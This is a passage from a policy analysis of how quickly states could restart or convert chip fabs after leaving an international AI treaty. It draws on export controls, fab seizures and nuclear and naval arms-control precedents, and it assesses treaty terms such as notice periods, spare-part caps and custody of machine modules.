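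Russia was more forceful with the Danish brewer Carlsberg, placing its Baltika breweries under state management in July 2023. The breweries kept producing beer. That October, Carlsberg ended Baltika's right to use its international brands but could not stop the breweries from making their local brands. Carlsberg sold the business in December 2024.

A chip fab would have less room to compromise than a car plant, because a Lada still drives without airbags but a processor missing one layer of wiring doesn't work. Russia could also get cars and parts from China, while China couldn't get EUV machines from any country outside the present group of suppliers. Foreign fabs that use older processes would be easier to keep running, since Chinese companies could give them more help.

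### How American licences limit the fabs in China

The United States already controls much of the equipment that the Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China receive. When it restricted tool exports to advanced fabs in China in October 2022, it let the foreign-owned ones keep buying. In 2023 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a more lasting exemption by adding them to an expanded Validated End-User programme, under which suppliers could send approved sites most American goods without a licence.

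The US government announced the end of this arrangement on 29 August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, said in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it would license equipment to keep existing fabs running, but did not intend to do so for expansions or upgrades. Its rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), took effect on 31 December and was expected to generate 1,000 extra licence applications a year. TSMC's Nanjing plant lost its authorisation on the same date. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* explains that the affected fabs now need licences for controlled items even from their own parent companies.

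Just before the old authorisations ended, the United States approved annual licences for 2026. These licences limit how much suppliers may ship, and SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for Dalian in November, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company also wanted to fill empty clean-room space at Dalian with equipment. It argued that the extra production would help pay for two memory plants in New York, which could cost $45 billion. US officials had neither approved nor formally refused the equipment.

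Upgrades have continued despite the policy against them. Samsung aims to process 40,000 wafers a month of more advanced, 286-layer flash memory in Xi'an by December 2027, according to Kwon. SK Hynix reportedly has permission to make flash memory with up to 240 layers in Dalian. However, TrendForce relayed a report that the controls had contributed to delays in converting equipment and raising yield at Dalian. It is unclear how much of the equipment for these upgrades the United States has licensed.

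The companies can also move tools they already own. *Memory Giants' China Investments Soar in 2025* (TrendForce, 2026) cites reports that SK Hynix's equipment investment in its Chinese fabs grew tenfold in 2025, partly because it brought in machines from South Korea and sent older ones back. About 90 percent of these transactions involved Wuxi. They complied with US rules, but they show that a host country can gain better machines without toolmakers shipping any new ones.

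The quantity limits may matter more for breakout than the annual renewal. A fab that is allowed to import only about a year's worth of American parts can't build up a five-year stock for a government to seize. The limits would matter less if the fab had older stocks or could get Dutch and Japanese parts separately. The United States could also stop new shipments as soon as China announced its withdrawal, before any seizure.

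Getting replacement machines would be slow even with permission. SK Hynix told investors in *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026) that deliveries can take more than a year when demand is high. A seized fab probably could not order from the machines' makers at all.

### Would the risks deter a seizure?

A government that seized a foreign fab would deter other investors. For China, the direct loss of Korean investment would be small compared with what it might hope to gain from advanced AI. Samsung and SK Hynix invested about 1.5 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian in 2025, according to business reports cited by TrendForce. The United States has more to lose because TSMC has pledged $165 billion for its Arizona plants and has built only part of what it promised.

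Under investment treaties, owners of seized fabs can claim money rather than the return of their fabs. China's agreements with South Korea require compensation for seized property and let investors take disputes to international arbitration. Taiwanese companies have weaker protection because China's 2012 agreement with Taiwan does not give them the same access to arbitration. Even a large award may be hard to collect. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to the former owners of the oil company Yukos, and Russia still hasn't paid.

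American law could delay a seizure more than a treaty claim would. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. But the government might not need to take ownership. It has used the Defense Production Act to make companies put its orders first, and it could use similar powers to direct a fab's output. TSMC might obey to avoid losing the plant.

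China could threaten to seize South Korean-owned fabs to discourage South Korea from joining sanctions. TrendForce estimates that SK Hynix's plants in China made 35 to 40 percent of the company's DRAM and 40 to 45 percent of its NAND flash in 2025, so South Korea would lose a large part of its most important industry's output if China seized them. The current memory shortage makes the threat stronger. If South Korea responded to a seizure by cutting off its remaining exports, Chinese electronics makers would lose some of their memory supply.

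Retaliation would also be a weaker deterrent after withdrawal. If other governments had already cut off sales of tools and chips to China because it left the treaty, they would have fewer penalties left to impose for seizing a fab. They could keep some leverage by holding back some penalties and saying they would impose them only after a seizure. China might still seize the fab if it thought the owner was about to disable the plant or evacuate its engineers.

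A government that believed advanced AI was essential to its survival would probably accept all of these consequences to seize a fab that could make accelerators. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* raises the similar possibility that Gulf states might try to seize the AI chips they host if AI became important enough. A government would have much less reason to seize a fab that makes flash memory. China would probably gain more by letting Samsung keep running its flash memory plant in Xi'an, unless it urgently needed the machines for parts.

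### Does foreign ownership lengthen breakout?

A foreign-owned fab is usually harder to use in a breakout than a domestically owned one, but the host still has more capacity than if the fab did not exist. That extra capacity matters most in the United States, which could start from a working line at TSMC's Arizona plant instead of adapting accelerator designs to Intel's process, even if losing Taiwanese engineers and masks reduced output. Packaging would probably limit American production before the fab's ownership did.

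Foreign-owned fabs in China would add little to the first cluster because none of them can currently relieve the shortage of HBM. The fab in Wuxi might do so later. If China could convert a tenth of that fab's wafers to HBM at the yields Epoch AI assumes for CXMT, the fab would supply enough HBM for roughly 49,000 of Huawei's 950DT accelerators a month, more than twice the monthly average with Chinese HBM in 2026. But converting the fab and testing the new memory with Huawei's chips would probably take more than a year, and by then China could already have a 100,000-chip cluster.

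## What do past arms agreements show about restarting declared facilities?

No state has ever taken chip factories out of a treaty, but several have restarted nuclear plants that an agreement had limited, and others have kept weapons or ships ready for the day a limit ended. Their speed depended largely on what the agreement had done to the equipment. There are four main options:

- Freezing stops a plant but leaves everything in place, usually under seals and cameras.
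- Disabling takes out or cuts enough parts that the plant can't run until someone repairs it.
- Removing takes whole machines out of the plant and puts them in storage.
- Destroying leaves the equipment beyond repair.

### North Korea restarts a frozen site

North Korea's nuclear site at Yongbyon has a small reactor, a plant that makes its fuel, and a reprocessing plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. Under the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze all three and stopped building two larger reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then stayed at the site for eight years.

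North Korea ended the freeze on its nuclear facilities in less than three weeks, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). On 12 December 2002, it told the agency that it was lifting the freeze. On 21 December it cut most of the seals at the reactor and obstructed the cameras, and over the next three days it did the same at the used-fuel pond, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. On 27 December it told the inspectors to leave, and the last two left on 31 December.

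North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that only one day remained because it had announced a withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. The United Nations does not recognise the 2003 withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but the inspectors had already been gone for ten days when North Korea announced it.

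North Korea said the reactor was running again in February, about two months after the first announcement. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, saw it operating in January 2004 and described his visit to the U.S. Senate. North Korean officials told him that they had reprocessed all 8,000 used fuel rods between mid-January and the end of June 2003. Hecker found the storage pond empty but could not confirm that the reprocessing plant had run. The officials gave a reprocessing rate of 375 kg of uranium a day. At that rate, the roughly 50 tonnes in the rods would take about 133 days, so the dates are plausible.

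The old fuel rods mattered more than the restarted reactor because they already contained enough plutonium for several bombs, while the reactor could make only about 6 kg a year, roughly enough for one. Similarly, if a state already had a large stock of AI chips, that stock would matter more than the chips its restarted factories could make.

The freeze did much more damage to the unfinished reactors. North Korean officials said the medium-sized one had been within a year of completion in 1994. In 2004, Hecker saw cracked concrete and heavily corroded steel there. North Korea never resumed construction, and in 2010 Hecker saw large cranes dismantling the reactor. Part of the fuel plant had also decayed so badly that North Korea abandoned the building. The freeze barely delayed the restart of existing production, but it ruined North Korea's best chance of expanding it.

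### Disabling Yongbyon

North Korea shut down the Yongbyon site again in July 2007 under a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In October it agreed to disable the plants. Hecker (2008), in *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)*, lists the 12 disabling steps as the site's officials defined them. Workers took furnaces and lathes out of the fuel plant, cut pipes in the reactor's cooling system, stripped the inside of the cooling tower, and removed the machinery that moved used fuel into the reprocessing plant. By February 2008, the officials counted ten of the 12 as complete.

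These steps were meant to make a restart harder but not impossible. North Korea kept all the equipment it had removed, which Hecker saw as a hedge in case the deal failed. Hecker estimated that a restart at that point would take 6 to 12 months. It would take 12 to 18 months if North Korea also emptied the reactor and sold its unused fuel or made it unusable. If North Korea went on to dismantle the site, Hecker expected no plutonium production for five to ten years.

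Much of the difference between the two shorter estimates came from the fuel. Bending the unused fuel rods would add several months to a restart, because North Korea would have to recast and machine them again. Selling them would add about a year. An essential supply can therefore matter as much as the machines that use it, as Chinese chipmakers have found with high-bandwidth memory.

The gradual schedule also gave North Korea leverage. It began removing only 30 rods a day from the reactor instead of 80, complaining that the other countries were late with promised fuel oil. The deliveries were late, according to the staff report in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008). North Korea demolished the cooling tower in June 2008, but on 26 August it said it might restore the disabled plants, because the United States wanted an agreement on verification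 before removing North Korea from a list of state sponsors of terrorism (Crail, *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*).

An IAEA spokeswoman quoted by PBS (2008) said the reprocessing plant had no seals or cameras left by 24 September. UN News' *DPR Korea* reported that North Korea had told inspectors it would bring nuclear material into the plant within a week. The United States took North Korea off the list in October, and disablement resumed. The IAEA later confirmed that the plant had reprocessed nothing before April 2009.

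### How quickly North Korea undid the disablement

North Korea made its final break with the IAEA on 14 April 2009, ending all cooperation after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch. The inspectors took down their seals the next day and left the country on 16 April (IAEA, 2009). On 25 April, North Korea said it had begun reprocessing again, and it later said it had finished by the end of August. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) gives these dates and adds that the agency could not check what happened in the plant after its inspectors left.

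If its account is right, North Korea restarted the plant within ten days. Hecker had expected the repairs to take months, but North Korea may have done some of them the previous autumn.

The reactor stayed shut for four more years. On 2 April 2013, North Korea announced plans to restart it. Satellite images showed workers digging trenches nearby between March and June, apparently for a new cooling system. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2013) concluded that the reactor might not need its old cooling tower. 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) described an image from 31 August that showed steam rising beside the reactor hall. In 2014 the IAEA reported further signs consistent with operation since late August 2013, according to DW's *N Korea reactor may be operational* (2014).

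The restart took about five months from the announcement, and perhaps six from the start of digging. Demolishing the cooling tower looked dramatic on television but did little to delay the restart, because a reactor can release its heat in other ways. Negotiators of a chip treaty could make the same mistake by requiring the destruction of something conspicuous, such as a fab's gas plant, that its owner could easily replace.

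North Korea also used a building at the declared site to house equipment that it had never declared. In 2008, its officials told Hecker that they had no uranium enrichment programme. In November 2010, they showed him about 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines used for enrichment, in a building at the fuel plant. They had renovated the building and installed the centrifuges in the 19 months since the inspectors left. North Korea must have acquired the technology earlier, and probably many of the parts as well. A state could similarly install undeclared chipmaking tools in a declared fab soon after leaving a treaty.

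### Iran's centrifuges

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In July 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment for a decade or more. It had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, but the agreement let it enrich uranium with only 5,060, all of them its oldest model. Most of the others went into storage under IAEA monitoring. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67 percent. Uranium hexafluoride is the gas used in centrifuges.

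The negotiators wanted to raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. In this setting, breakout time means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. It does not include making the bomb, so it is closer to the time a state needs for its first batch of processors than to the time it needs for a training cluster. A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed / enrichment work the centrifuges can do in a year

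Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units. Each of Iran's old centrifuges could do about 0.9 units a year, so the 5,060 machines together could do about 4,550 and would have needed around 13 months. Starting from the small permitted stock of enriched uranium would have shortened this, but rearranging the machines would have added time.

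The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to break them one at a time. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stock of enriched uranium and on the level of enrichment. The agreement had allowed Iran to keep about 1,000 centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant, but not to feed them uranium. On 5 November Iran announced that it would enrich uranium there again, and four days later inspectors confirmed that the machines were doing so. Iran also brought some centrifuges back from storage, which took months.

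Iran reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 percent in April. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated its breakout time at about 12 days. Newer centrifuges had increased Iran's enrichment capacity, but its stock of enriched uranium had done more to shorten the breakout time by reducing the work that remained. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

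Iran's breakout time fell from a year to less than two weeks in under four years, without Iran formally leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran could have moved much faster, but it set its pace for political reasons, taking each step partly to get sanctions relief. Under an AI treaty, a state might similarly exceed its chip limits a little at a time, so that other governments had no obvious point at which to respond.

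### Arak's concrete core

The same agreement treated Iran's unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak very differently. As designed, the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. In January 2016, Iran removed the reactor's core vessel and filled its openings with concrete. With help from China and later Britain, it then began work on a redesigned reactor that would make far less plutonium.

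The reactor had still not operated when Israel bombed it in June 2025, more than nine years later. In that time Iran had raised its uranium enrichment from the permitted 3.67 percent to 60 percent. The long gap doesn't prove that a new core would have taken nine years, because Iran never openly tried to restore the original design. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in 2019 that the country had secretly bought spare tubes for the vessel before filling the old ones. Destroying a machine gives less protection if the owner has already bought another, possibly without inspectors knowing.

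### What can anyone calculate about Iran now?

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days. They destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that a new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

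The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer establish the size, composition or location of the stock, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started first. In November 2026 the agency said it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether there was nuclear material in it. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" that month (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

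The bombing probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, but nobody outside the country can now say by how much, because they don't know how much enriched uranium or how many working centrifuges Iran has left. Governments that bombed fabs after a treaty exit would face a smaller version of this problem. They could see from satellite images whether a large fab had been rebuilt, but could lose track of finished chips and stored tools.

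### Iraq's plan of 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and soon afterwards ordered a crash programme to build one nuclear bomb. It planned to use fuel from its research reactors near Baghdad, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied and the IAEA inspected about every six months. The fuel contained enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb. Iraq wanted to extract the uranium chemically, enrich part of it further and have the weapon ready by April 1991.

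This was a plan to cheat rather than break out openly, since Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors in that November. They found all the fuel in place because Iraq had not yet started cutting it up. Allied bombing ended the project in January 1991, and Iraq revealed it only in 1995. The eight-month schedule was probably too optimistic, because Iraq had not finished its bomb design and had to build the equipment to extract the uranium.

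Iraq could consider such a short schedule because it had the fuel and a secret weapons programme with thousands of trained staff. Baker (2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*) writes that Iraq's near success persuaded policymakers to greatly strengthen inspections, and finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. However, that record is about detecting violations, so it doesn't cover open breakouts like North Korea's.

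### Spare warheads after New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It did not limit warheads in storage, so both countries could take warheads off their missiles and keep them. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, estimated that the United States could load about 1,900 more warheads and Russia about 1,000. That would more than double the American deployed force and increase the Russian one by about 60 percent. Analysts generally expect loading to take days or weeks for bombers and months for submarines, which have to return to port. Land-based missiles would probably take longest because crews have to work through the silos one at a time.

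The treaty also let the United States disable four missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines instead of cutting them out. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the tubes were unusable. In 2025, the US Congress provided $62 million to make tubes usable again, with work to begin no earlier than March 2026, the month after the treaty expired. Under an earlier treaty, START, the United States disposed of hundreds of old B-52 bombers much more permanently. Workers cut them into pieces with a giant blade and left the pieces in the open for Soviet and later Russian satellites to see.

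Reloading stored warheads is fast because they are already built, so it is a better comparison for stored AI chips than for fabs. Making new warheads has been far slower. The United States stopped mass-producing plutonium warhead cores in 1989, when it halted work at its Rocky Flats plant for safety and environmental reasons. It still had not returned to volume production by 2025, despite having the designs, the plutonium and a large budget. No treaty caused this loss, but it shows how hard it can be to recover a manufacturing skill after most of the workforce has left.

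### Japanese ships built for conversion

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers. The London treaty of 1930 exempted many naval support ships from limits if they were slow, lightly armed and not fitted for aircraft to land on. In the 1930s Japan therefore built submarine tenders and seaplane carriers that complied with the rules when they entered service, but had hulls suitable for a hangar and flight deck so that shipyards could later turn them into aircraft carriers.

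Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Japan started building several of the convertible ships around the time it gave notice. The navy hoped to convert each one in only a few months.

In practice, most conversions took about a year. The unfinished submarine tender *Takasaki* entered the yard in January 1940 and left that December as the carrier *Zuihō*. The yard had planned to convert another tender, *Taigei*, in about three months, but it took nearly a year. An American bomb caused some of that delay, and replacing the ship's unreliable diesel engines added more. Still, conversion was much quicker than building a carrier from scratch. The large carrier *Shōkaku* took more than three and a half years to build, though it carried more than twice as many aircraft as *Zuihō*.

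Converted aircraft carriers also needed trained pilots, and Japan was running short of them when two former seaplane carriers, *Chitose* and *Chiyoda*, entered service as aircraft carriers around the end of 1943. In October 1944, Japan used both ships as decoys with few aircraft aboard, and lost them.

Japan's ships are the closest precedent for a state that builds fabs while planning for a later breakout. The owner of a phone-chip fab could follow every rule while quietly giving the fab enough clean-room space, power and packaging equipment to make accelerators. The rules would have to cover what a facility could be converted to make as well as what it makes now.

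### What made some restarts faster?

| Equipment | Condition before the restart | Time to bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow centrifuges, 2019 | In place, without uranium | Four days |
| Yongbyon reactor, 2003 | Frozen for eight years | About two months |
| Yongbyon reprocessing plant, 2009 | Disabled, perhaps partly repaired | Ten days, by North Korea's account |
| Yongbyon reactor, 2013 | Disabled, cooling tower demolished | About five months |
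| Japanese support ships, from 1940 | Designed for conversion | About a year |
| Larger Yongbyon reactor | Unfinished when frozen | Never completed |
| Arak reactor core | Filled with concrete | Not restored after nine years |

The Yongbyon reactor is the best comparison because the country, the machine and probably many of the staff were the same for both restarts. Disabling it lengthened the restart from two months to about five, a real but small gain for months of supervised work and years of negotiation. In every case, equipment that its owner kept was running again within about a year, while the two reactors that never ran afterward were both unfinished when the restrictions began.

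The effect of skill is harder to separate from the effect of equipment, because states that kept one usually kept the other. Hecker reported that North Korea postponed retraining Yongbyon's workers, so the people who had taken the plants apart were still there to repair them. Iran kept developing better centrifuges within the limits of its nuclear agreement, so it knew more when it began breaking those limits than when it signed.

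The cases are few, and their timing reflects what governments wanted as well as what engineers could do. North Korea waited four years to restart its reactor but might have managed it sooner. Iran might have rebuilt Arak if it had valued plutonium more than enriched uranium.

### Why fabs would be slower

These categories match the starting conditions for fabs fairly well. A fab making AI chips under monitoring resembles Iran's permitted centrifuges, an idled fab resembles Yongbyon while it was frozen, and stored chipmaking tools resemble stored centrifuges. But most of the nuclear restart times are too short to apply to chips.

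North Korea could produce the graphite and natural uranium its reactor used. Iran made its own centrifuges, though it bought some materials abroad. Other governments therefore had few spare parts to withhold when the restarts began. Most of today's fabs depend on foreign parts and materials, so a restarted fab might soon lose output if other governments withheld them.

Chip manufacturing also leaves much less room for error. The Yongbyon reactor could make plutonium even with improvised cooling, but a modern processor goes through more than a thousand process steps, and a serious error in any one of them can ruin the wafer. The Renesas and Samsung fabs needed weeks or months to recover from shutdowns far shorter than Yongbyon's eight-year freeze. Centrifuges produce enriched uranium within days of receiving gas, but even after a perfect restart, a fab would need at least five months to get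 from its first wafer to a working accelerator, so it could not match Fordow's four days.

Plutonium stays useful much longer than AI chips do. Plutonium that North Korea separated in 2003 would still work in a bomb today, and a few kilograms can change a country's military position. AI chips lose much of their value within years, so a state would have to keep its fabs running. This difference would shrink under a treaty that stopped chip design from advancing, because old chips would then lose value mainly through wear.

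The formula for Iran's breakout time also relies on having a single material to measure. The IAEA treats about 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh what a country has. No particular number of AI chips is known to be dangerous, and the silicon and gases used to make them are also used to make chips for phones and cars. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors count the AI chips themselves, but inspectors could learn little from that count about how many more a fab could make after the state left the treaty.

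High-bandwidth memory is probably the closest equivalent to a controlled nuclear material. A treaty body could limit how many stacks each state held, much as the Iran agreement limited enriched uranium. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas Huawei already sells an accelerator that doesn't use high-bandwidth memory.

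## Which treaty terms would lengthen breakout?

A treaty can slow a breakout through its exit clause, which sets the rules for leaving, or through physical limits that apply from the day the treaty takes effect. Physical limits, such as keeping some chipmaking machines in another country, are more dependable because a state that ignores the exit clause still can't use those machines.

### How much notice should a state give?

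Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a state leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, the state must get rid of its advanced chipmaking equipment and every AI chip cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. It can transfer them to a custodian approved by the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, or make them permanently inoperable. Other members would then certify that the state could no longer build dangerous AI.

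A state that did all this would have no advanced fabs left to break out with. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. One of them later wrote in an online discussion that they had little confidence in the particular terms because they lacked expertise in the subject. They also expected governments to negotiate hard over the terms.

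Finke recommends only four months' notice and doesn't require the departing state to surrender anything. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and has begun building a data centre for them. The notice period is short to protect departing members, who need to be able to leave before that country catches up, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The MIRI draft sets a longer notice period because it aims to protect the states that stay. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

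Existing treaties cover a wide range:

| Treaty or proposal | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |
| MIRI draft | 12 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year |
| START | 6 months |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| New START | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days |

A four-month notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of those in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

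If a treaty has a fixed end date, everyone knows years in advance when it could expire. Finke proposes an agreement that ends after five years unless its members extend it by two, but warns that AI developers who expect it to lapse could spend the last part of the term preparing. A chipmaker could likewise time new equipment and chip designs for the expiry date.

### What notice adds

The time between a state's announcement and its first new cluster depends on how much it has already done:

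time from notice to a cluster = N + B − P

N is the notice period, B is the breakout time with no advance work, and P is the critical-path work that the state finishes before it leaves, all in months. The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the finishing date, so completing a data centre early adds nothing to P if the chips would have arrived after its original completion date.

Suppose B is 10 months and P is 6 months. With 12 months' notice, the other parties have 16 months from the announcement to the cluster. With 4 months' notice, they have 8 months. If the state ignores the notice period, N is zero and they have 4 months. A P of 6 months is realistic because having chips at every stage of production shortened the total by that much in the earlier example of a state already making AI chips.

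In all three cases the cluster is ready four months after the state leaves. Notice gives others more warning, but it doesn't lengthen the breakout. Notice may shorten the breakout, because the state can spend the notice period preparing.

A treaty could limit this by tightening its rules once a state gives notice. For example, it could bar the state from starting new AI wafers from that day. By the stage times given earlier, wafers already in the fab would take 17 to 34 weeks to become finished accelerators, which inspectors could follow into declared data centres. The production line would hold no unfinished AI chips after 12 months, making P much smaller, but would probably still hold many after four. This is a good reason to prefer the longer notice period, although the state would still have its masks and experience.

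### When notice fails

Governments have sometimes respected notice periods even when they badly wanted to leave a treaty. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and waited the required six months. But when it gave six months' notice of leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in February 2019, it suspended its own obligations at the same time, accusing Russia of cheating. Russia suspended its obligations too. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START without withdrawing. A state that accused others of breaking an AI treaty could similarly reduce the effective notice period to zero by suspending its obligations immediately, while claiming to act lawfully.

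A fixed notice period also becomes less useful as computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other, that stop improving their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it resumed after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips.

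Gan's model uses illustrative inputs and concerns secret cheating, but extra chips would also help a state that left openly. As the stock of chips grew, a notice period that was adequate when the treaty began could become too short within a few years. Negotiators could lengthen the period on a schedule or, better, cap chip production to slow that growth.

### Which terms would limit the equipment?

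Physical limits can raise B, reduce P, or keep the state from using the AI chips it already has. Some appear in published proposals. Others follow from the bottlenecks described earlier, and nobody has tested them in a negotiation.

| Term | What it would mainly delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on spare parts | Continued production after a cut-off | Inference from the bottlenecks |
| Tracking or sealing uninstalled tools | Expansion of working fabs | Tracking is a published proposal, sealing an inference |
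| Foreign custody of masks or machine modules | Restarting an idle line | Inference |
| Limits on stored memory and on packaging | Finishing the accelerators | Inference |
| Dividing the supply chain between blocs | All new production | Published proposal |
| Dismantling fabs instead of idling them | Restarting production | Inference |
| Data centres in third countries | Use of existing chips | Published proposal |
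| AI chips that need renewed permission | Use of existing chips | Published proposal |
| Mutual shut-off switches | Use of existing chips | Published proposal |

Most of the published ideas would affect existing chips and do little to slow production. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four included shut-off switches for AI chips, but only two included export controls on chipmaking equipment.

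### Spare parts and uninstalled tools

A treaty could cap each fab's stock of critical parts at, say, three months' use. If suppliers cut a state off on the day it left the treaty, its fabs would begin to run out of parts at about the time they finished their first new wafers, which take 10 to 20 weeks to process. Output would then fall, much faster at a fab that relied on EUV machines than at a Chinese fab with DUV machines.

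Inspectors could count large modules such as lasers by serial number and compare the totals with the toolmakers' shipping records, but they could not realistically count every seal and ring. The main drawback of limiting spares is that a fab becomes more vulnerable to earthquakes and late deliveries. Its owner could reduce that risk by keeping a larger reserve in another country and importing parts as the fab used them.

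Uninstalled tools need a different rule. The treaty could give owners a few months to install each new machine in a declared fab, and require any machine not installed by then to be sealed in a monitored store. The store should preferably be abroad, because a state that left the treaty could break the seals and use the machines. For foreign machines at least, toolmakers' sales records would also give inspectors the total count they now lack. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips, mainly to guard against secret fabs. Chipmakers would lose some flexibility, since they often order tools a year or more before they need them.

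### Masks and machine modules

Masks are easy to lock away, but a state with the layout file and a mask shop could soon replace them. If it had no mask shop of its own, the delay could be much longer. Masks could be held abroad for designs that a fab had stopped making, but a fab needs the masks on site for any accelerator it still produces.

Removing parts from the machines would cause a longer delay. Workers could take a laser, a wafer stage or part of the optics out of each idle scanner and ship it abroad. Inspectors would check the serial numbers once, then make sure that nobody fitted a replacement. A state that couldn't make the missing part might need years to restore the machine, unless it had secretly bought a spare, as Iran did for its reactor at Arak.

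The owner would have to trust the custodian to store the modules properly and return them when the treaty allowed production again. Engineers would then have to realign and test every scanner. A neutral country would be a more acceptable custodian than a rival, but a rival would have a stronger reason to keep the modules after a breakout.

A treaty could also leave the machines complete but locked. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security chip, the guarantee processor, that would sit beside each AI chip and check or enforce agreed rules. The paper suggests locking the machines that make this processor to one approved design, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other.

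A similar lock could in principle keep a phone-chip fab from making accelerators. It would be harder to operate at a large foundry, which makes hundreds of designs and would need authorisations constantly. Once the state left the treaty, its engineers would also have unsupervised access to the machines and could work on breaking the lock. The lock would have to hold for months to lengthen breakout much.

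### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory is a good target for a stockpile limit because several states are short of it. Suppose a state makes 20,000 accelerators a month under the treaty, each with eight stacks of memory, and may store one month's supply. It would leave the treaty with 160,000 stacks, a fifth of the 800,000 needed for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

The cap would most slow a state that imported its memory, such as Taiwan. South Korea would make more memory itself. The effect on China would be somewhere in between, and China could fall back on Huawei's accelerator that uses slower memory.

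Verification would depend on monitoring the few companies that make these memory stacks, because the stacks are easy to hide. Each is about the size of a fingernail, and 800,000 would fit in a lorry. The MIRI draft already calls for monitoring memory production, so a limit on stockpiles would be a modest addition. Smaller stockpiles would make accelerator production more vulnerable to interruptions in memory supply.

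Packaging lines are much harder to hide or move quickly. A treaty could cap each state's packaging capacity at what it needs for its permitted output, which would stop it from building spare capacity to use after leaving. But phone and server chips also use advanced packaging, so inspectors would have to decide which lines could handle large accelerators.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could divide the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make AI chips alone. For example, one bloc might make the processors and another might package them.

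If it lasted, this division would probably delay a breakout more than any limit on stocks, because the state would have to build an industry it lacked. It would also be the hardest term to get. China has spent years trying to end its dependence on foreign suppliers, and the United States is building packaging plants at home. Both would have to stop these efforts, and each would have to accept that the other could halt its chip supply during any dispute.

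### Should unused fabs be idled or dismantled?

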